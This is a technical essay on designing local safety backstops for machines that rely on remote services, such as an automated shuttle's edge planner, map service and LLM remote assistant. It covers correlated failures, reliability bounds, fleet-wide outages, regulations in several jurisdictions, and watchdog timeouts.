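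Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations much higher than 0.01. Pairs of networks trained on the same images had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images reduced this to between 0.57 and 0.66, while giving them different architectures made almost no difference. Using different views of the same object helped more, though not enough to make the errors independent. These were small networks that classified handwritten characters and tiny pictures, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how errors would correlate between a camera and a laser scanner on a road. Proving that a correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

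Similar doubts apply if a language model replaces the shuttle's remote assistant and a second model checks its answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

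*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents in which one hands its work to the other. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between the agents' failures, but choosing that model from another company did not significantly reduce it further.

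None of these studies tested driving decisions, but they give designers good reason not to treat a different supplier as evidence of independence. A backstop that measures distance with a laser scanner and applies a fixed rule has less in common with a language model than another language model does.

### Pairing a complex delegate with a simple backstop

Independence is easier to defend if the backstop is so simple that it may have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby analysed systems that pair a complex channel with a simple one, prompted by the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. The main channel there has about 100,000 lines of software, too complex for anyone to claim it is faultless, and its target was a failure probability of no more than 10⁻³ per demand. The second channel is hard-wired, does much less, and doesn't depend on software. Either channel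 can shut down the reactor.

Littlewood and Rushby describe the complex channel, A, in the usual way, by the probability p_A that it fails on a demand. For the simple channel, B, they instead use the probability p_B that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. If p_B is 0.01, about one in 100 channels designed and checked in the same way would be imperfect.

1. The system fails only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect. If B is perfect, it always catches the failure.
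2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
3. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. B either contains a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore does not change the chance that A fails on this demand. The chance of both is p_A × p_B.

This argument holds even when some demands are hard, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on. The argument cannot be used with two complex channels, since everyone expects both to contain faults. The assessor would then need to know how far the same demands are difficult for both channels, which is rarely possible.

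#### Doubts about shared assumptions

The argument treats p_A and p_B as known numbers. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and evidence about one channel can affect beliefs about the other. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor should also worry about B, which has to meet the same requirement. The product bound does not resolve this problem, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to it in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand...*.

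Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into one number, C, the chance that the channels share a flaw. They assume that if the flaw exists, the system fails on every demand. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates for the two channels without the shared flaw. In their example C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻², which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. They took the value of C from British nuclear practice, which recommends that nobody claim less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults.

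An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005 illustrates C. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The system judged one of its two fuel-control computers healthier than the other, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit was monitoring the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to disregard that unit unless both fuel computers had failed. Both the control and the alarm failed because the system counted a computer as healthy even when it could not command the pumps. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

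A related result lets an assessor work with levels of confidence. If she is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, she can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. She gets these figures by multiplying the two bounds and adding the two doubts, 5 and 10 per cent. The resulting 15 per cent doubt is large for a system that carries passengers.

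#### What this means for the shuttle

The shuttle's backstop monitors a planner that never stops working, so there are no separate demands. Littlewood and Rushby give a version for this case, in which the system's hourly rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most

M + F × P.

Here F is the delegate's hourly rate of dangerous failures, P is the chance that the backstop is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures in whatever the two share, such as sensors. M corresponds to βλ in the beta-factor model. With illustrative figures of 10⁻⁴ an hour for F, 10⁻³ for P and 10⁻⁶ an hour for M, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, and M again accounts for most of it.

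The shuttle can use this result only for part of its backstop. A rule that rejects any trajectory passing within a metre of a detected object (an illustrative distance) is simple enough that its software may be perfect. But the rule relies on an object detector, and detectors are known to miss people sometimes. The chance that the detector is imperfect is therefore 1, and the product bound gives it no credit. Littlewood and Rushby similarly argue that how well a monitored property matches the real danger varies from one occasion to the next, so the match has a reliability rather than a chance of perfection. The rule can therefore have a P, but the detector needs a q, which brings uncertainty about dependence.

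### Availability and safety

Service contracts usually guarantee a level of availability, the share of time for which a service works. An availability of 99.9 per cent allows 0.001 × 8,760 = 8.76 hours of outage a year. Whether an outage hurts anyone depends on the fallback. Passengers simply wait if the shuttle loses its server at the depot, but if it loses the server in the middle of a junction and can only brake, it may block an ambulance or be hit from behind.

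The number of interruptions matters as well as their total length. The same contract allows the 8.76 hours to be a single outage or 31,536 interruptions of one second each. Suppose, for illustration, that each interruption triggers a minimal-risk manoeuvre with a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. The single outage would then cause an average of 10⁻⁶ injuries a year, and the short interruptions would cause about 0.03.

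Availability also does not measure whether answers are correct. A server could have 100 per cent uptime while sending trajectories that arrive on time but would steer a shuttle into pedestrians. A server that sends nothing whenever it detects an internal fault has lower uptime, but it may be the safer choice for a shuttle with a good fallback.

A backstop turns some dangerous failures into loss of service, and it also causes nuisance interventions. These can happen at any time, whereas a backstop can miss a failure only when the delegate fails. If the shuttle checks five trajectories a second and wrongly rejects one in a million (illustrative figures), a nuisance intervention will occur about every 56 hours of driving. Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore separately measure the danger a monitor removes, the danger that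 remains and the availability lost. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied these measures to systems that use cameras to help aircraft land. Combining different types of monitor improved safety by almost the sum of their separate gains, but availability fell as monitors were added.

A nuisance intervention can be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, on which a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, reset part of the electronics. The pilots' main displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

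### Why averages mislead for fleets

If each of a fleet's 1,000 vehicles stops unexpectedly once in 10,000 hours on average, the fleet averages one vehicle stop every ten hours. This average is the same whether the vehicles stop one at a time or a failed server stops all 1,000 together once every 10,000 hours.

Suppose the operator of a 1,000-vehicle fleet has five recovery crews, and each crew takes half an hour to clear a vehicle (illustrative figures). If one vehicle stops, it blocks the road for half an hour. If all 1,000 stop together, each crew has 200 vehicles to clear, and the last one moves after 100 hours.

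| | Vehicles stop singly | Vehicles stop together |
|---|---|---|
| Average for each vehicle | 1 stop in 10,000 hours | 1 stop in 10,000 hours |
| Average for the fleet | 1 stop every 10 hours | 1,000 stops every 10,000 hours |
| Time to clear the road | Half an hour | 100 hours |
| Total time vehicles spend blocking roads, per 10,000 hours | About 500 hours | About 50,000 hours |

A real fleet will have both kinds of stop. With these figures, if only 1 per cent of each vehicle's stops have a fleet-wide cause, that 1 per cent accounts for about half of all the time vehicles spend blocking roads. A fleet-wide stop would then happen once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running, so several years without one are weak evidence that the operator can ignore the risk.

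The operator should estimate how many vehicles could stop at once and compare that number with how many its crews and the city can handle. Neither the average stop rate nor a single vehicle's safety integrity level (SIL) gives this number. They also don't show how many vehicles could act on the same wrong answer at once. If the map service sends every shuttle the same false speed limit, 40 shuttles may speed past the same roadworks in one morning, even though each meets its own failure target on average over the year.

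### When to use worst-case bounds

A worst-case bound is the better choice when it already meets the target. If the shuttle's planner may fail dangerously on at most one demand in 10,000 and the backstop has a proven q of 10⁻⁴ for every failure that matters (illustrative figures), the designer doesn't need to argue for independence, or repeat that argument every time the supplier updates the server.

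Worst-case bounds are also useful when an average would hide the harm or depend on guesswork. A fleet-wide failure may be unacceptable even if it is too rare to affect the average. Past failure rates do not predict what an intruder will do, because the intruder chooses when to act and what message to send. A new service may have no failure history from which to estimate how often its failures coincide with the backstop's.

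But when the dependence is unknown, adding a backstop lowers the bound only if q is smaller than p. Suppose the delegate fails on one demand in 1,000 and the shuttle's detector misses an obstacle on one demand in 100. The bound is then 10⁻³, the same as with no backstop. If the backstop in fact catches 95 per cent of the delegate's dangerous failures, it reduces the risk to 5 × 10⁻⁵, but someone who relied only on the bound might leave it out.

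The remedy is to measure how often the backstop misses on demands where the delegate has actually failed, although collecting enough of those failures takes a lot of testing. For a chain of four AI agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues raised the reliability they could guarantee from 25 to 41 per cent by adding four more measurements of how the agents succeed or fail together, without assuming independence. They also prove that if an analyst assumes the wrong mathematical form for the dependence, more data only increases the analyst's confidence in a wrong answer.

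Bounds are also too pessimistic when caution has its own dangers. The *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, require that an accidental chain reaction be possible only after at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes. For long-term waste storage, however, they acknowledge that traditional worst-case assessments can lead to very conservative limits. They recommend considering an approach that weighs the risk of a chain reaction against other harms, such as the radiation dose that workers receive while preparing the waste packages.

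The shuttle has a similar trade-off because stopping in traffic is not safe either. Expected values are more useful here. Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rates of missed failures and nuisance interventions by the harm each causes, then add the results. Suppose, for illustration, that missed failures happen 10⁻⁶ times an hour and cause 1,000 units of harm each, while nuisance stops happen once in 100 hours and cause 0.1 units each. Both contribute 0.001 units an hour, for a total of 0.002. A stricter check that halved the missed failures but doubled the nuisance stops would raise the total to 0.0025, making the shuttle more dangerous overall.

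## Deciding which delegated functions need a local backstop

Designers disagree about whether every delegated safety function should have a local backstop, because a backstop can cause harm as well as prevent it. Some think a machine must always check what it receives from an external service. Others would omit the check if the service is reliable enough, or if the machine has nothing to compare the answer with.

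### The case for checking everything on board

Cryptography can prove who sent a radio message and that nobody altered it, but it can't ensure that the message arrives. A jammer, a lorry parked in front of an antenna or a crowd of phone users can block or delay it, and the machine's designer controls none of these. Any remote function will therefore be unavailable at some point, and on-board functions will then determine what the machine does.

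The remote computer is also outside the designer's control. Ali and colleagues point out that a cloud-assisted machine depends on cloud providers, software supply chains, access credentials and stores of trained models, as well as the network. They list misconfigured services, unsafe model updates and compromised credentials among the failures that can change a machine's physical behaviour. The supplier may change the service after a safety assessment, whereas an on-board check changes only when someone updates the machine.

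The number of shuttles that share a server also matters, because an intruder in the server can endanger people near all of them at once, while an intruder who takes over one shuttle endangers only the people near it. Giving each shuttle a local check with a proven miss rate would limit that risk for the failures the check covers.

Ali and colleagues argue that cloud control is trustworthy only if it has a certified local fallback, among other things. This is a weaker requirement than checking every answer from the cloud, especially since they would let an edge computer outside the machine control some fast safety functions.

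### The case for leaving some checks out

The opposing argument is that a delegate can itself be a safety device, engineered and certified like any other. Two certified technologies support this but also show how much a machine has to keep on board.

#### Safety controllers on ordinary servers

Factories used to run safety logic only on special controllers with duplicated hardware. Siemens now offers a fail-safe version of its virtual factory controller, the Simatic S7-1500V, which runs as software on a general-purpose server and is certified by the German testing organisation TÜV. Siemens Mobility has put a railway interlocking, the system that prevents conflicting train routes, on standard computers at Achau in Austria.

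An ordinary processor can make a calculation error without anyone noticing, so the software has to expose such errors itself. One established method is coded processing, which multiplies every number by a constant before calculating. With the constant 97, for example, 5 becomes 485 and 7 becomes 679. Their sum is 1,164, which is 12 times 97. If a faulty circuit changes the sum to 1,165, the error is detectable because 1,165 is not divisible by 97. A random wrong number would still pass about once in 97 times, so real systems use much larger constants. They also add a signature to each variable to expose swapped variables, and a time marker to expose values left over from an earlier cycle. Train protection on line A of the Paris RER has relied on coded processing since 1989.

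The server sends its result over an ordinary network to an output module on the machine, and this module can cut power to a motor. The module checks every message for errors, order, sender and age. If no valid message arrives within a set time, it switches its outputs off. Even a certified server therefore depends on a timing check and a fallback on the machine.

The module does not check whether the server's decision was right. Coded processing shows that the server ran its program correctly, but a program with a design error will still produce wrong answers with valid codes. Confidence in the program comes from strict development rules and independent assessment. Such confidence is reasonable for a short program that stops a press when someone opens a gate, but much harder to achieve for a trajectory planner that contains neural networks and receives frequent updates.

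#### Satellite navigation for aircraft

An aircraft landing in cloud can use satellite navigation for guidance down to about 60 metres above the runway. A drifting satellite clock or a disturbance in the upper atmosphere could shift the aircraft's calculated position, and the aircraft may be unable to detect the error. Integrity services such as WAAS in the United States and EGNOS in Europe guard against such errors.

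1. Ground stations at precisely known locations receive the satellite signals and measure the errors.
2. A central computer calculates corrections and an upper bound on the error that remains for each satellite.
3. Satellites in geostationary orbit broadcast these figures to aircraft.
4. The aircraft's receiver combines the bounds with the satellites' positions in the sky to calculate a protection level, a distance that its position error should almost never exceed.
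5. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit for the approach, the receiver warns the crew, who must not continue with that guidance.

For these approaches, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) allows a 2-in-10-million chance per approach that the error exceeds the limit and the service fails to give a warning within about 6 seconds.

The aircraft has more of its backstop on board than the factory machine does. Its receiver discards expired corrections and checks whether the guidance is good enough. That check relies on the service's error bounds, so it can't detect errors in the bounds themselves. A receiver can make a more independent check if it has at least five satellites in view. It needs four to calculate its position and the time, and the fifth lets it test whether the measurements agree. If guidance fails, the crew climbs away and either tries again or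 diverts.

A certificate of this kind applies only to the use it was written for, so the aviation certificate shows very little about a shuttle's safety on a street. The alert limit for these approaches is 40 metres sideways, while a traffic lane is about 3 metres wide. In the 6 seconds allowed for a warning, a shuttle at 50 km/h travels 83 metres. The service also can't measure signals that bounce off buildings near the vehicle, a common cause of position errors in towns.

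#### When a check does more harm than good

As a delegate becomes more reliable, a larger share of the backstop's interventions are mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a delegate gives one dangerous answer in a million, and that an on-board check catches 99 per cent of the dangerous answers but also rejects one safe answer in 10,000. In 100 million answers, the check stops 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 safe ones. It reduces total harm only if letting a dangerous answer through does more than about 101 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a safe one.

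A check easily meets that condition in a factory where an unnecessary stop loses a minute of production, but it may not when each intervention means hard braking in traffic. If the delegate's dangerous answers became ten times rarer, the ratio would have to exceed 1,000. A check that was worth having for an experimental service can therefore become harmful as the service improves, unless engineers also reduce the check's false alarms.

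This is a sound argument against poor checks, but it depends on knowing the external service's error rate, which an intruder or a bad update can raise without warning.

### Where the two sides still disagree

Much of the dispute disappears once designers say which part of a backstop they mean.

| Part of the backstop | Safety controller on a server | Satellite-guided approach | What remains in dispute |
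|---|---|---|---|
| Timing check | The output module switches off if valid messages stop. | The receiver discards expired corrections. | Almost nothing |
| Content check | None on the server's decision | The receiver compares its protection level with the alert limit and may cross-check satellites. | Whether a certified delegate needs one, and what to do if the machine has no independent evidence |
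| Full on-board replacement | None. The machine stops. | None. The crew climbs away. | How long the machine must manage alone |

Neither example justifies leaving out the timing check. The check needs only a clock and the message, and it seldom requires judgement about the outside world. Certifying a distant server cannot establish that its last message arrived. The time limit is still hard to choose, especially for data that rarely changes, such as maps.

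The main disagreement is over whether every delegated answer needs a content check. Requiring one would rule out radio-based railway signalling, one of the safest ways of running trains, because a train can't verify its own permission to move. That makes the requirement hard to defend. But a machine that can't verify an answer may still be able to limit the harm from a wrong one. The shuttle, for example, can refuse to exceed 50 km/h without knowing the local speed limit. The case for universal checking is much stronger if limits like this count as checks.

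Where the machine has independent evidence, anyone who wants to omit the check should have to show that the delegate's certificate covers wrong decisions as well as computer faults, that it remains valid after updates, and that unnecessary interventions would do more harm than the check prevents. A fixed factory program might meet all three conditions, but a road vehicle's remote planner probably could not at present.

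A local backstop rarely needs to replace the external service fully for safety, although an operator may want a full replacement to avoid interrupting operations. The machine only has to operate without the service until it reaches a safe condition, which might take half a second for a robot arm and several minutes for a vehicle in a tunnel.

### A procedure for deciding

The designer should go through these steps for each delegated function separately, assuming at first that there is no backstop.

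1. Severity. Work out the worst credible harm from a missing answer and from a wrong one. If neither can injure anyone, the function needs no safety backstop.
2. Time. Compare the time to harm with the time the machine needs to detect the error, react and complete its fallback. Suppose the shuttle's trajectory leads towards a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. The shuttle needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h, which leaves 8 metres, or just under 0.6 seconds, to detect the danger and start braking (illustrative figures). Anyone who proposes that a remote monitor should catch the error has to fit its network delay into that time as well.
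3. Fallback. Ask whether the machine can reach a safe condition from every situation in which it uses the delegate. If stopping at once is always safe, a timing check and a brake are enough for a missing answer. Otherwise, the machine needs enough on-board ability to reach somewhere safe, or it should not use the delegate in that situation.
4. Observability. Ask whether on-board sensors or stored data can reveal a wrong answer within the time from step 2, without relying on the delegate. If they can, include a content check unless there is strong evidence for leaving it out.
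5. Evidence for the delegate. If the machine can't observe the error, safety depends on the delegate. Ask who assessed it, for which use and against which failures, and whether the assessment covers updates. Ali and colleagues rank evidence from mathematical analysis through simulation, hardware tests and field trials to certified or audited services. For a severe hazard that the machine can't observe, only the last of these is likely to be enough.

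If the answers to steps 4 and 5 are both no, the designer has to change the operation. The machine can move more slowly, keep away from people or get a second source of information. If none of these works, the designer should not delegate the function. Adding an on-board check that can't detect the error would not reduce the risk, even though it would make the safety documents look better.

The design should include a timing check whenever step 1 shows that someone could be hurt. The check adds little overhead, and even well-certified delegates need one.

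### Applying the procedure to the shuttle

A faulty trajectory from the edge server can kill someone within seconds, and the server has no safety certificate. The shuttle's own sensors can detect most obstacles in its path. The shuttle therefore needs to check both the timing and the content of the trajectories it receives, with each check fast enough to meet the 0.6-second limit. It must also be able to steer and brake by itself for the 4.6 seconds it needs to stop, or longer if it must clear a junction first. It does not need a second complete planner for this.

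The map service rarely sends new information, and a wrong speed limit harms nobody until someone steps into the road, but the harm can then be severe. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, a shuttle braking from 30 km/h stops after 12 metres, while one braking from 50 km/h is still moving at about 31 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. These figures are illustrative and ignore reaction time.

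The shuttle's camera can't always detect a temporary speed limit, because the sign may be missing or hidden behind a van. The camera can still serve as a partial check if a sign is allowed to lower the map's limit but never to raise it. When the camera doesn't read a sign, safety depends on the service, so every limit should have an expiry time, and the operator should require evidence about how the service enters, stores and confirms its limits. If the supplier can't provide that evidence, the shuttle could drive at 30 km/h on every stretch where roadworks are possible. This would slow the route but keep the shuttle from relying on a service that nobody has shown to be safe.

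A mistake by the remote assistant could also kill someone, but here the shuttle has more time because it slows or stops before requesting help. It can check the manoeuvre, though it can't directly check the assistant's judgement. Whatever the assistant says, the shuttle can avoid driving over anything taller than 10 centimetres, pass objects at no more than 5 km/h, and stop if something moves towards its path. At that speed, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it stops within about 75 centimetres (illustrative figures). With these limits, the assistant decides only whether the shuttle may creep past an object, and a wrong answer is much less likely to hurt anyone.

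To keep the shuttle from waiting for an answer in a live lane, the operator should either choose a route where it can always pull over first or equip it to leave the lane by itself.

The voluntary standard ISO 7856 sets performance requirements and test procedures for remote support of low-speed automated vehicles, and covers predefined routes and communication delay (ISO, 2025). A related ISO standard treats low speed as up to 32 km/h, so a designer could use ISO 7856 as a guide for a 50 km/h shuttle, but complying with it may not be enough.

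### What the law requires

The law may require a backstop even when a designer concludes that the function doesn't need one. Legislators have focused mostly on lost connections, and less on answers that arrive on time but are wrong.

#### China

China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary for European companies, the standard covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a driver must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where the system handles its own fallback. These vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. The industry ministry will enforce the standard through type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model.

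In June 2026, eleven weeks after a lost cloud connection stranded robotaxis in Wuhan, the ministry announced that the draft was ready for approval. The public comment period was 17 to 24 June (新华网, *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见*, 2026). According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the draft says that when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the system must use its local equipment to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself and must not leave the problem to remote assistance.

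This is a journalist's paraphrase of the draft, so a manufacturer should work from the final Chinese text. The exact wording matters because a "reasonable control strategy" could mean braking in the lane or driving on to a lay-by, and these require very different on-board equipment. TechNode reports that the final standard covers remote assistance. The scope of the recommended standard it replaces, as translated in Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), lists driving, fallback and the interface with people, but does not mention remote assistance.

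Cities add their own rules. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, describes measures Shanghai has applied to test and demonstration vehicles since 30 October 2026. An immobilised driverless vehicle must make a minimal-risk response, and its operator must send staff to it within 15 minutes. Each remote safety officer may supervise one vehicle, or up to three with approval. A fleet-wide failure could make the 15-minute rule very hard to meet.

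#### United Nations rules

UN vehicle regulations let participating countries recognise one another's approvals. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the text of Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. The UN notified the member countries on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force six months after that notification unless more than one-fifth of them object.

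The text does not yet define remote support. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, which means disabling automated driving from a distance. Under a proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both cover support with tactical decisions while the vehicle continues to perform the entire driving task.

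According to a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain suggested in October 2026 considering new requirements for how a vehicle must perform when expected remote support does not arrive. This suggests that experts do not think the present text fully covers the problem. Any change will take time. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that seven governments, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed a timetable in November with final draft amendments due by January 2029. The same guide describes a draft interpretation that would let a vehicle combine sensor data with map data when it performs the driving task in real time. This would allow map services in principle, but the interpretation is not binding and does not specify how dependable a map must be.

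#### European Union and Germany

The EU approves fully automated road vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, last consolidated in March 2026). The regulation allows a "remote intervention operator" to help the vehicle from outside but not to drive it, because the automated system has to continue performing the driving task. For automated transport services on predefined routes, which would include the shuttle, the French transport ministry's *Automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2024) states that the safety demonstration must include remote intervention if the system relies on it to operate safely. The shuttle's operator would then have to analyse the remote assistant and the radio link as parts of the safety system.

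German law is more specific. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has required an autonomous vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it or approve manoeuvres remotely. Section 1e(2) requires the vehicle to maintain sufficiently stable radio connections that are protected against unauthorised interference, and to put itself into a minimal-risk condition if the connection breaks off or someone gains unauthorised access to it. The Act therefore requires a timing check and a fallback.

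The same section also requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre that the technical supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, whether or not they are taking part in traffic, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself into a minimal-risk condition instead. A German operator therefore can't defend a shuttle that obeys its remote assistant without checking, however well trained the assistant is. The law does not specify how a vehicle should recognise a danger that it has already failed to interpret, so in practice the check is likely to depend on simple physical tests, such as the speed and distance limits described for the shuttle.

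#### Machinery in the EU

The EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies to factory robots and other machines from 20 January 2027. Under Annex III, a failed or faulty wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot arm will usually meet this requirement by stopping automatically, as under the present directive. A machine carrying a suspended load may have to hold or lower it first.

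The regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse trucks, a remote supervisor may stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, and the machine may not operate unless this supervisory function is active. If supervision depends on a network, the machine needs an on-board way to detect that the function has been lost.

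An independent body needs to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A company that moves person detection to a learning model in the cloud should therefore expect outside scrutiny of that model, in addition to any safeguards it builds into the robot.

#### Drones and road vehicles in the United States

American drone policy puts more emphasis on approving the external service. In 2024, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up procedures for approving third-party services that support drone flights. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. Under a new Part 146, companies that supply safety-related flight data would need an FAA certificate. Their services would include strategic deconfliction, which compares planned flights to keep two drones from using the same airspace at the same time.

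A drone can't work this out alone because it doesn't know other operators' plans, which is a good reason to certify the service. The proposal would not rely only on the provider, since drones would also have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position, whether or not those aircraft appear in a shared plan. Agencies often change proposals after public comment, so operators need to check the final wording before relying on either provision.

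The federal safety agency NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on remote assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, comments are open until 31 July 2027. Because the guidance is voluntary, it will not by itself require manufacturers to fit a backstop.

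## Detecting silence, delay and damaged messages

A timing check has to work over a network that the machine's designer doesn't control. Factory engineers solved much of this problem in the late 1990s, when they began sending emergency-stop signals over the same cables as ordinary data. Their methods also work for robots and vehicles, but the time limit is harder to choose for a moving machine.

### The black channel

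Under the black-channel principle, safety software at each end of a network adds checks to every message, and the receiver discards any message that fails one. The principle assumes nothing about the network itself, so designers don't have to prove that every cable, switch and radio link is reliable. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains how this works in PROFIsafe, a protocol for sending safety signals over factory networks. The same messages can travel over copper, optical fibre or Wi-Fi.

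PROFIsafe uses four measures. A sequence number reveals lost, repeated or reordered messages. A code for each connection reveals messages that reach the wrong device. A checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents, reveals damage because the receiver's own calculation no longer matches it. The receiver also has a watchdog, a timer that restarts whenever a valid new message arrives. If the timer runs out, the receiver goes to its safe state.

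The OPC Foundation uses similar measures in OPC UA Safety, a protocol for exchanging safety data between industrial controllers. According to its specification, a damaged message has at most a 4 in 10 billion chance of passing the checksum. With ten damaged messages an hour, at most about 4 × 10⁻⁹ an hour would pass undetected, which is 4 per cent of the dangerous failure rate that SIL 3 allows. The protocol also stops delivering data if errors become too frequent, so a noisy radio link causes many more stops than undetected errors.

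A checksum detects only accidental damage, because an intruder who changes a message can calculate a new checksum to match. The draft European standard prEN 50742 therefore adds cryptography to safety messages. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, measured the effect on a chain running from a wireless sensor to a controller. The cryptography added only 0.36 milliseconds of delay on the sensor's radio link, but the longer messages took up capacity. With a 5-millisecond cycle, one radio track could serve eight devices without safety checks, four with them, and two once the messages also carried an authentication code. A few extra bytes matter much less for a trajectory, which is already a longer message.

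The request-and-reply method in OPC UA Safety would also remove a weakness in the shuttle's timing check. If the shuttle calculates a trajectory's age from the server's timestamp, a wrong network time signal can make an old message look fresh. In OPC UA Safety, the receiver starts its own timer, sends a numbered request and waits for the matching reply, so it needs only one clock. However, messages must then travel both ways, which raised the average delay over a private 5G network from 15 to 27 milliseconds in tests by Beuster and colleagues.

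The shuttle could number each set of sensor readings in the same way and require the server to return the number of the set it used. The shuttle could then calculate the age of those readings without relying on the server's clock. Roadside cameras would still need synchronised clocks, since their pictures don't come from the shuttle.

The black channel protects messages between two devices, but it does not protect against errors inside either device. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, sent PROFIsafe stop signals by radio to a walking robot, which stands still and keeps its balance if the link fails. The receiving software runs on the robot's ordinary Linux computer, which is not safety-rated, so Ding and colleagues claim no safety rating for that part. The sending end can also fail. On the Cambrian Coast line, two programs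 kept confirming that their connections worked after the program between them had stopped. Regular messages are useful evidence only if they come from the software that performs the safety function.

The table shows which check catches each of the failure classes from the shuttle's list.

| Failure | Check that catches it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Watchdog | Nothing, but it reacts only after the timeout |
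| Late answer | Watchdog or timestamp | Delays that a wrong clock hides, if the check uses timestamps |
| Outdated answer | Sequence number for an old message; age of the oldest observation for a new message about an old scene | Old observations that the server labels as new |
| Corrupted answer | Checksum | A very small share of damaged messages |
| Forged answer | Sender identity, protected by cryptography | Messages from an intruder who controls the server |
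| Overload | Watchdog | The cause, since the shuttle notices only late or missing answers |
| Wrong-answer failure | None | A punctual trajectory that passes through a parked van |

The last row is why the shuttle also needs content checks.

### Setting the timeout

The time available before harm sets an upper limit on the timeout. It is natural to assume that a machine with a 100-millisecond timeout reacts to any failure within 100 milliseconds, but it can take more than twice as long. The OPC Foundation's *Safety communication layer management* describes the worst case, which looks like this for the shuttle:

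1. The shuttle sends a request and starts its timer. A danger appears just after the server has read the request, so the reply doesn't take it into account.
2. The reply arrives just before the timer runs out, and the shuttle accepts it.
3. The shuttle sends the next request, but the network loses either the request or the reply. The timer runs out a full timeout later.
4. The shuttle checks its timer only once in each control cycle, so it may notice one cycle late.

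The reaction can therefore take up to

2 × timeout + one control cycle.

In the earlier example of a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the shuttle had about 0.57 seconds to start slowing down from 50 km/h. If its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and its control cycle lasts 0.02 seconds, twice the timeout can be at most 0.35 seconds, so the timeout can be at most 175 milliseconds. These figures are illustrative.

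The timeout must be at least as long as the slowest answer from a healthy service. If the request and the reply each take up to 30 milliseconds, planning takes up to 60 and the shuttle's own processing takes up to 20, the minimum is 140 milliseconds, and any timeout from 140 to 175 milliseconds would work. If the radio delay doubled to 60 milliseconds each way, the minimum would rise to 200 milliseconds, and no timeout would be both short enough for safety and long enough for normal operation.

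The shuttle would then have to slow down. At 30 km/h it needs less than 12 metres to stop, which leaves 3.4 seconds before it must start slowing down, so the timeout can be as long as 1.6 seconds. A speed limit that depends on connection quality may therefore be more useful than a faster server.

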